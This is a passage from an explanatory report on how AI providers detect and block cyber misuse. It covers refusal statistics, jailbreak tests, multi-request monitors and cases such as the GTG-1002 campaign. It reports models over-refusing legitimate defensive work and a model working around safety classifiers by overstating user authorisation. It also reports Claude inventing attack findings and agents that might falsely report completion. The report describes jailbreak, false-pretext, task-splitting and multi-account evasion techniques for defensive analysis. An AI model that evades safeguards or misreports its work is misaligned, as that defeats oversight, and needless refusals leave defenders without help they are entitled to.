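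The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, rather than averaging the two figures. If so, adding prompt checks to answer checks raises recall in cybersecurity by less than one percentage point. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 95%. They evidently miss mostly the same cases, so adding a layer can improve protection much less than its own recall would suggest.

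Whether detection failures are independent also matters in long attacks. OpenAI argues that serious misuse in this field takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an intruder has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. Suppose an attack has five risky steps and the monitors have an 80% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, all five steps go unnoticed only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if one trick works at every step, an intruder who gets past the first check will get past the rest. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, and worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task.

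A recall figure also needs a false-positive rate beside it. OpenAI reports both for biology in the card for GPT-6 Astra, using tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation that evaluates biological risks. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. The changes could reflect better judgement, a stricter setting or some of each, but readers can at least see how many more benign requests were blocked. OpenAI's recall table for GPT-5.6 doesn't show how many harmless requests the same monitors stopped.

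### Testing against people who try to get through

OpenAI tests how its models respond to deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, which recall on a fixed set of examples does not measure. It uses other models to write jailbreaks and counts how many its own models refuse. In its cybersecurity test, which leaves out the classifiers and monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Of two smaller models from the same generation as Astra, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%.

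This is a large improvement, but the comparison favours the newer models. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and it trained Astra against some of the same automated attackers. To limit the effect of that training, it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. A model can also score high by refusing too many requests, and OpenAI says this may explain some of Luna's results.

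Even a low failure rate gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's second jailbreak test accounts for persistence by using automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

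Other tests cover the whole set of safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of offensive security tasks. When the safeguards did not intervene, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made improvements.

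That zero applies to one known attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the same model's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round reported at launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with little loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

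Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read OpenAI's exact policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would need longer, but criminals can keep trying for months after a release and share what works. The result is good evidence that a determined and skilled attacker could get past GPT-5.6's safeguards, though it doesn't show how many real attackers did.

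Tests of GPT-6 Astra went better. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they had more information than an ordinary user, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

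Resistance to jailbreaks does not always improve from one model version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card that OpenAI published in November for its newest models. OpenAI had seen the models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz judges that this solved only part of the problem.

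SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar weakness in biology, which outside testers found before release. They switched off the biological classifiers on an early version and asked for help evading screening, and the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the failure could easily have gone unnoticed if the testers had not tested the model without its classifiers.

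Some government tests leave out the safeguards. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Both models broke in. This test measures how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, which is c_m in the blocking rule, but not how often the safeguards succeed.

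### Figures that are missing

To judge a provider's real-time blocking, an outsider would want to know its recall, its false-positive rate and how both change with the provider's threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives the recall of its cybersecurity monitors on a difficult test, but not the number of test cases or the false-positive rate. Anthropic gives neither rate in its account of Fable 5's classifiers, and says the safety margin is larger than before but not by how much. Neither document gives the harm of a missed attack relative to that of a blocked defender, although the size of a safety margin implies a relative value.

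OpenAI says its public card summarises an internal report and omits details that attackers could use. That is a good reason to withhold which kinds of attack a classifier tends to miss, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall false-positive rate. An intruder would learn little from that rate about how to get through, and security teams could use it to decide whether they can depend on the model.

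## How often legitimate security work is blocked

Outside researchers can measure a model's false-positive rate if they have requests they know to be legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, analysed 2,390 prompts, each with the model's answer. The prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect working computer systems while professionals attack them. Every prompt was written by an authorised defender, so if the aim is to detect malice, every refusal was a false positive.

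### What the students' requests showed

The study covered three models from 2024, so its results do not describe current products. Together, the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, refused 6.6%. The rates also varied with the wording and the task.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate |
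|---|---|
| Contains an attack word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack word | 11.2% |
| States authorisation, for example by mentioning the "blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% |
| Does not state authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
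| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack words nearly tripled the refusal rate, but most refused prompts contained none of the eleven the researchers searched for. The reported percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and that these accounted for roughly one in eight refusals.

Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered prompt, a program that used only attack words and statements of authorisation picked the refused one 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning was right 83% of the time. The models probably refused prompts because of their overall resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders can hardly avoid.

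Students who said that their work was authorised were refused more often than those who did not. This may be because people explain themselves more when a task sounds alarming, so the researchers removed the statements from the prompts and kept the technical content. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of the fall may be chance, because the researchers reworded prompts that the models had refused, and models sometimes answer a request that they refused the first time. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation, but that figure seems to be based on about ten prompts.

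Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may draw a model's attention to the request's sensitivity, or that models have learned to associate it with jailbreaks. Intruders make false claims of this kind, as Anthropic's espionage case showed. If intruders make such claims more often than real testers do, a model is right to treat them as a warning sign. Honest defenders then do better to leave the statement out, and the provider loses true information.

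### How reliable the refusal counts are

A program searched the 2,390 answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help", and for phrases such as "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain the second phrase, and the researchers did not read every answer, so the 34.3% for malware analysis may include good answers. The program also assigned prompts to tasks by keyword.

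Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. That does not quite follow for the overall rate, because the sample was not typical: the program flagged half of its answers but only 12% of the full set. Their agreement figures imply that the researchers rejected 35 of the program's 100 refusals and found 5 refusals among the 100 answers it had passed. If both proportions held across the full set, the errors would nearly cancel out and the true rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable, since wrong labels are probably concentrated in tasks where a good answer has to mention harm.

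Some of the refusals may also have been deliberate policy. One student wanted to train the team with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider that judges requests by their content might refuse that request from anyone.

### Measurements of newer models

Recent models refuse much less of this work on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test with 61 benign or dual-use requests, such as checking websites for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times in Claude Code without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The model helped in 98.4% of these attempts and refused 90.3% of the attempts at 61 malicious requests. Anthropic chose the prompts itself, so the result is not directly comparable with the competition's.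 Still, it suggests that most wrongful blocks in Fable now come from the classifiers around the model.

The classifiers also interrupt work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that activated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

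To test how often safeguards block defensive work, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two less capable models. This ordering is consistent with a wider safety margin for more capable models.

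### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Fable 5 was suspended within days of the launch and later returned with an additional classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

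Programmers noticed blocks and switches to the older model when a prompt or project file contained terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook", according to the IT news site it-daily. Programmers use "hook" for a place where one program lets another insert its own code, so the word is common in ordinary software. It is unclear whether these words caused the blocks. A user sees the block and a suspicious word nearby, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation may have reacted to something else.

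Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of all sessions, meaning that at least one request in the session went to the older model. The figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity, and it includes any sessions in which the classifiers correctly caught malicious requests.

The share of legitimate security work that Fable 5 blocked could be far higher than this rate, which covers all sessions. Suppose 300 of 10,000 hypothetical sessions concern security, and the classifiers step in during 400 sessions, 240 of them about security. The reported rate would be 4%, even though the classifiers had interrupted 80% of the security sessions. The rate also counts each session once, whether it contains one blocked request or fifty, and it is based on early data from before Anthropic added the stricter classifier.

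### What later versions changed

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same change as a 60% reduction in false positives.

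The two descriptions mean different things. If Fable 5's classifiers intervened 100 times, 70 of them wrongly, 60% fewer interventions would leave 40, while 60% fewer false positives would leave 58 (28 wrong and 30 correct). Fable 5.1 also allows everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Some of the fall in interventions may therefore come from a more permissive policy rather than more accurate classifiers.

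Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. If both reductions applied to the same kind of use, about 16% of Fable 5's cyber interventions would remain (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate is rough because the September figure is for Claude Code and the November figure covers three products. The percentages also don't give the current rate of interruptions. If Fable 5 interrupted a user in 20 of every 100 sessions, Fable 5.2 would interrupt them in about three, which is still a nuisance.

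Fewer blocks could also mean more missed attacks, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published a recall test on examples of harmful cyber activity, and the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. This makes a large loss of recall unlikely. But the test cannot detect small differences between systems that score that high, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that Anthropic thought to include.

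Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing on purpose. Anthropic does not count these blocks as false positives, so the false-positive rate leaves them out even when the user is a hired tester.

### Who bears the cost

How much a block disrupts a user's work depends on what they can do next. In Anthropic's apps, the older model answers the request instead. If the request came from a customer's own software, it is blocked by default with no substitute answer, according to The Decoder, so the customer has to arrange an alternative.

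Refusals harm incident responders mostly by delaying them. Responders are trying to work out what an intruder has done while the intruder may still be active, and they need to discuss malware and stolen passwords in detail. The 2024 models refused many such requests. Anthropic now classes incident response and containment as benign and says Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger less often on them.

Students need to learn how attacks work before they have an employer or a client who can vouch for them. Google found intruders posing as students in competitions, so a student's truthful explanation can sound like a known pretext.

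Blocked requests probably hurt small firms more than large ones. Pogorelec notes that any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without passing the checks for direct access. A two-person consultancy on an ordinary subscription has to apply for direct access or go without it. It is also less likely than a large firm to have someone who can do the refused work by hand.

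Campbell and colleagues worry most about autonomous defensive agents, such as one that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and then hardens the system. If the model refuses one step, a person can reword the request, but an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. Developers also tend to tell such agents that they have authorisation, which may make refusals more likely. The researchers did not test any agents, so this is a prediction from single questions and answers.

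Newer evidence partly supports it. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material an agent had to read, Fable 5.1's safeguards switched to the older model in about half the coding runs. The test contained far more attacks than ordinary programming does, but a defensive agent also spends its time reading hostile material.

The claim that agents cannot rephrase blocked requests is out of date. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A defensive agent could do the same after a wrongful block. It would then be behaving like an intruder who rewords a request until it gets through, which is what providers are trying to prevent. It would be safer for the agent to stop and report the block to a person, but this would lose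 some of the speed that made an agent attractive.

Wrongful blocks also hurt the provider. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, says that customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce them, but its lost sales do not compensate a hospital whose responders lost an hour.

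### Was the extra blocking worth it?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first model of this class only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It says it chose overly broad safeguards for Fable 5 so that it could release the model to everyone else quickly, and it promised to narrow them later. On this view, a blocked programmer is no worse off than before the launch, because Opus 4.8 is still available, and benefits from Fable 5 whenever the classifiers don't block a request. The reductions in September and November support the promise to narrow the safeguards, at least for the blocks that Anthropic regards as mistakes.

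Critics reply that refusals burden defenders rather than attackers. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose models without safeguards, or remove a model's refusals by further training, while defenders in ordinary organisations use what their employer approves. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) adds that a Prague company reproduced the few of Anthropic's cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness (the software that directs a model and gives it tools). If intruders can get equivalent help elsewhere, there is less reason to refuse requests that are probably harmless.

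The strength of this objection depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 identified vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials and the less capable Opus 5 in 79.4%, so blocking such searches in the stronger model would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use the weaker one. But when given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in only 52.4%. Both models are Anthropic's, and an attacker's alternatives may be better or worse than Opus 5. Still, the results fit Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1, which let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but continued to block exploit writing. They also mean that penetration testers lose the model's help with exploit writing, where its advantage over the weaker model is greatest.

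## How misuse is found across many requests and accounts

An intruder who wants a clinic's patient records can split the work into separate requests, asking a model to list the programs running on a server, explain an error message from its login page, write a script that reads a database, and compress a folder. Programmers make requests like these every day. Real-time classifiers can miss such an attack because no single request reveals it. Linder and colleagues therefore want providers to add controls that combine evidence from many requests.

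### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose again that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that each request an intruder makes is of a type that intruders send twice as often as legitimate users do. One request moves the odds of malice from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 5,000, which is too low to justify a block if the threshold is 1 to 1,000, as in the earlier example. Four requests bring the odds to about 1 to 625, which is above the threshold, and ten bring them to about 1 to 10.

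A monitor can keep this tally as a running risk score. If it uses logarithms of the odds, it can add up the evidence instead of multiplying it:

score = log(starting odds) + log(m₁) + log(m₂) + … + log(mₙ)

Each m is a request's frequency among intruders divided by its frequency among legitimate users. A request that is more common among legitimate users has an m below 1 and lowers the score.

The sum is correct only if each request adds new information. Someone who scans a server for a good reason will probably ask about its login page too, so the second request may add almost nothing. A hired tester can also send the same sequence of requests as an intruder, from the first scan to the working exploit, so a running score is better at separating attacks from ordinary programming than at separating intruders from testers. That second task requires evidence of conduct that a tester would have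 little reason for, such as sorting stolen records by resale value or drafting a ransom demand.

### How well monitors with a memory perform

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from seeing earlier requests. They started with 582 harmful tasks, each of which other researchers had split into three to thirteen innocuous requests, and 583 benign sequences for comparison. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, played the agent and simulated its tools. In some versions, the researchers mixed benign requests into the harmful sequences. The monitors, also language models, gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raised a flag when the score reached a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of benign conversations triggered a flag.

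The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the attack.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks caught | Attacks with a well-timed first flag |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the overall aim | 96% | 17% |
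| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step has extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

When the monitors could see the earlier requests, the share of attacks they missed fell from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. But at least half of the attacks had no well-timed first flag, mostly because the monitors reacted too early, often to preparations that did no direct harm. The timing figures also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance. The figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the researchers fixed the threshold in advance on separate data. An early flag could still prompt a provider to watch an account more closely, but it is weak grounds for cutting off access.

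Judging the agent's actions also helps detect hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions, hidden in an email or web page, lead the agent to do harm its user never asked for. Given one hijacked conversation and one in which the agent ignored the hidden instructions, the monitor that judged the overall aim picked the hijacked one 52% of the time, little better than chance. The monitor that judged the agent's actions picked it 98.5% of the time.

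At a false-positive rate of 10%, a provider would have far too many flags to investigate them all. If 100 of a million conversations were malicious, the best monitor in the table would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag almost 100,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing those flags at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. The provider would need a stricter threshold or further automated checks before a person reviewed any flags.

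Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it arose. Most monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but a provider assessing the account might want them, because a refused request is still evidence about what the user wants.

The conversations were synthetic, and nobody was adapting their behaviour to avoid the monitor. Longer memory alone may not be enough to catch someone who does. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors given only more history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicious signs built up.

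A harmful task can also extend over separate conversations, as in the tests in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests stops checking the earlier ones once enough harmless requests follow. The paper's monitor instead keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and rereads them whenever the user sends a new one.

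The researchers tested the monitor on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. With Llama 3 70B, it ranked a malicious user above a benign one 86% of the time. When the same model judged single requests, it ranked the malicious one higher only 71% of the time. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. False positives rose significantly when malicious users diluted their requests with many harmless ones. The method also assumes that the provider can trace each request to one person. The models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but these weaknesses may persist.

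### Linking accounts and following leads

Intruders can make that assumption false by using several accounts. The ten requests in the earlier example multiply the odds of malice by 1,024 if they all come from one account, but they multiply each account's odds by only four if they are spread evenly over five.

Providers therefore look for behaviour that stays the same when a person changes accounts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts in turn to produce fake political news. The person's software asked for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expected the operation to return under new accounts and built detectors for its patterns of behaviour.

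Google describes tools that make it harder to link related requests and accounts. One group it associates with China tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that no provider would see all of the group's requests. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces these tools leave.

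Links between accounts can be wrong, however. Colleagues share a company network, strangers share a VPN, and security testers and criminals can download the same public attack software. A provider that links accounts only because they use the same tool may group a security consultancy with an extortionist.

People have to judge such cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from automated tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They review what the user was doing, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers. Unlike a conversation monitor, investigators can also ask the owner of a target system whether the activity was authorised.

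Outside tips can reveal misuse that the provider's own systems have missed. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, alerted Anthropic to a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator had used Claude to score staff articles for political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator relabelled them in neutral terms and carried on. Anthropic removed the account, but the station was already broadcasting the material daily.

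### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's most detailed account of an investigation covers the 2025 espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

A human operator entered a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked the overall plan, which the instances did not see. The operators also claimed to be running defensive tests for security firms, so the routine technical jobs Claude received came with an innocent explanation.

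Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At the campaign's peak, the group's systems made thousands of requests, several per second.

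The false claim gave the group enough time to start its campaign, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. By then, the group had broken into a handful of the targets, and Claude had extracted data and sorted it by its value to intelligence services.

Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

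A testing firm can have 30 clients and run fast automated tests, so neither the number of targets nor the speed proved that a crime was under way. The group also relied mainly on standard open-source tools that testers use. This helps explain why the case needed investigators as well as a detector.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Providers cannot rely on the model's record alone either, because a model's statement that it has entered a system does not prove that it did.

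Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own logs. Its September 2026 report contains many such indicators. Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work, 80 to 90%, from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish a calculation. That share doesn't measure who made the important decisions.

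MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue. It calls the group a "likely" China-linked actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution. The rest of its description closely follows Anthropic's, so it adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But its admission that Claude invented results makes its account more credible, because it weakens Anthropic's own claim that the attack was largely autonomous.

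### False pretexts in 2026

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, on attacks against Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty and asked it to test the federal tax authority's systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs and hiding the command history, because a genuine bug hunter needs those records for the report. The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

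According to Gambit, the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the victims were ten agencies and a financial institution. Among the reported victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied being breached.

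Gambit's researchers discovered the attack while looking for public traces of recent hacking, which included long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated their claims and banned the accounts. The public account of the case begins with this discovery by an outside firm, after the data had been taken. But Claude had already noticed during the conversation that the attacker's request to delete logs contradicted their claim to be a bug hunter, and had refused it. An account-level monitor could have recorded that refusal and applied more scrutiny to the attacker's next attempt.

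The attacker also used ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through networks and on how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts that broke its policies, and that it banned the accounts. The public evidence does not settle this disagreement. Neither AI provider had the attacker's full record, because the other held part of it.

Google reported another security pretext in May 2026. A group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and said it was auditing a router's software. The group wanted to find flaws that would let someone run commands on the router without logging in. Google describes the story as a false narrative and a simple jailbreak. Google does not report how much Gemini helped, or whether the group had attacked anyone before Google noticed.

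In a case from Anthropic's September report, the operators of a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia used Claude to build a system that controlled about 1,000 fake social media accounts. They presented the platform as a tool for cyber defence and countering disinformation. Claude refused some requests, including after it identified a document as material for political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. Anthropic's own detection systems found the operators' Claude account. The fake accounts were already active, but Anthropic saw no sign that their material had spread to genuine communities.

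Providers often have time to intervene in influence campaigns, because the operators may use a model for planning and writing long before they have an audience. Break-ins can leave much less time. In one attack, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An alert that reached an investigator the next morning would be too late to protect that company, though it could still help protect later victims.

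Google may have acted before the script that skipped a login step caused any harm. It worked with the software's maker to disrupt the planned mass attack. But Google discovered the flaw by studying the criminals' exploits, and it does not believe they had used Gemini, in which case monitoring Gemini's users could not have revealed the flaw.

### Why counts of caught offenders give no detection rate

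These cases show that providers catch some serious offenders, but not what share they catch. Calculating that share, known as recall, requires the number of malicious accounts they missed, which nobody knows. For example, Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. It caught 83% of the total if it missed another 168 comparable accounts, but only 10% if it missed 7,488.

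An increase in bans is hard to interpret for the same reason. Detection may have improved, misuse may have grown, or the provider may have broadened its rules.

The published cases are not typical even of the offenders who were caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September report. The offenders it catches may also be less careful than those it misses. Iranian propagandists in that report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were, but repeatedly named their institutions in their conversations with Claude. GTG-1002 attracted attention through sustained activity, and an intruder who asks only a few questions a week would leave much less evidence.

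Providers could also estimate recall by hiring testers to run staged attacks over several days from ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitors detected. Another method is to compare tips from outside researchers with the provider's own flags. If researchers reported 20 malicious accounts and the provider had already flagged 12 of them, that would suggest a recall of about 60%, provided that the 20 were typical of all malicious accounts. They probably would not be, since firms such as Gambit tend to find attackers who have left evidence in public. The estimate would still be more informative than a total number of bans.

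### Data retention and its cost to privacy

A provider can compare a request with earlier ones only if it still has some record of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that retained data lets the company study jailbreaks and respond to them. Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make successful ones narrow or expensive and relies on monitoring to detect and stop the attacks that get through. It acknowledges that the retention requirement has "real costs for us with customers".

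With the full text of requests, investigators can search the past month for other accounts that behave like a newly discovered attacker. They can also work out which systems an intruder entered and tell the owners what the intruder took. A provider could store less, since a running risk score is a single number and Brown and colleagues' monitor needs at most 30 requests per user. But investigators cannot re-examine a score when they learn something new.

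Thirty days may not be long enough for this. The attacks in Mexico lasted about a month, as did the hacking campaign that ran on stolen API keys. If a provider discovered such a campaign 45 days after it began and had kept only the last 30 days of data, it would have lost the first 15 days, which might include the pretext that first got the model to help. Longer retention would preserve more evidence but further reduce privacy.

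Storing conversations to detect misuse mostly reduces the privacy of legitimate users. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, the provider stores the conversations of 9,999 others to help it find that one. Security professionals have particular reason to object, because their conversations can contain a client's source code, passwords, incident logs and unrepaired flaws. A tester who has promised a client confidentiality may not be allowed to let a provider keep this material for a month. Anyone who stole the stored data could also learn from it how to attack the tester's clients.

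Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that their results do not show that such monitors are ready to control real traffic. Someone at the provider may read the conversations a monitor flags for human review, most of which are likely to be legitimate. A provider can limit the intrusion by letting reviewers open only flagged conversations, recording who reads them, and deleting unflagged conversations on schedule. But the monitor still has to scan every conversation.

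## How providers check who is asking

If a provider cannot judge a request by its wording, it can try to judge the sender. Several providers now run trusted access programmes, which loosen a model's safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

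Verifying who is asking gives a provider evidence that the wording of a request doesn't contain. Suppose the odds that a request for a working exploit is malicious are 1 to 100, and that 60% of legitimate testers can pass the provider's checks but only one intruder in 1,000 can. If the request comes from a verified account, the odds of malice fall to 1 to 60,000, far below the blocking threshold of 1 to 1,000 in the earlier example. But if one intruder in 20 can get a verified account, the odds fall only to 1 to 1,200. Looser safeguards also let an intruder do more harm, which lowers the threshold. The provider might therefore still have reason to block the request.

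### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing critical software. It later began expanding the scheme to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

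Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that a single programme would replace both. The new programme has three tiers, and members of each can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
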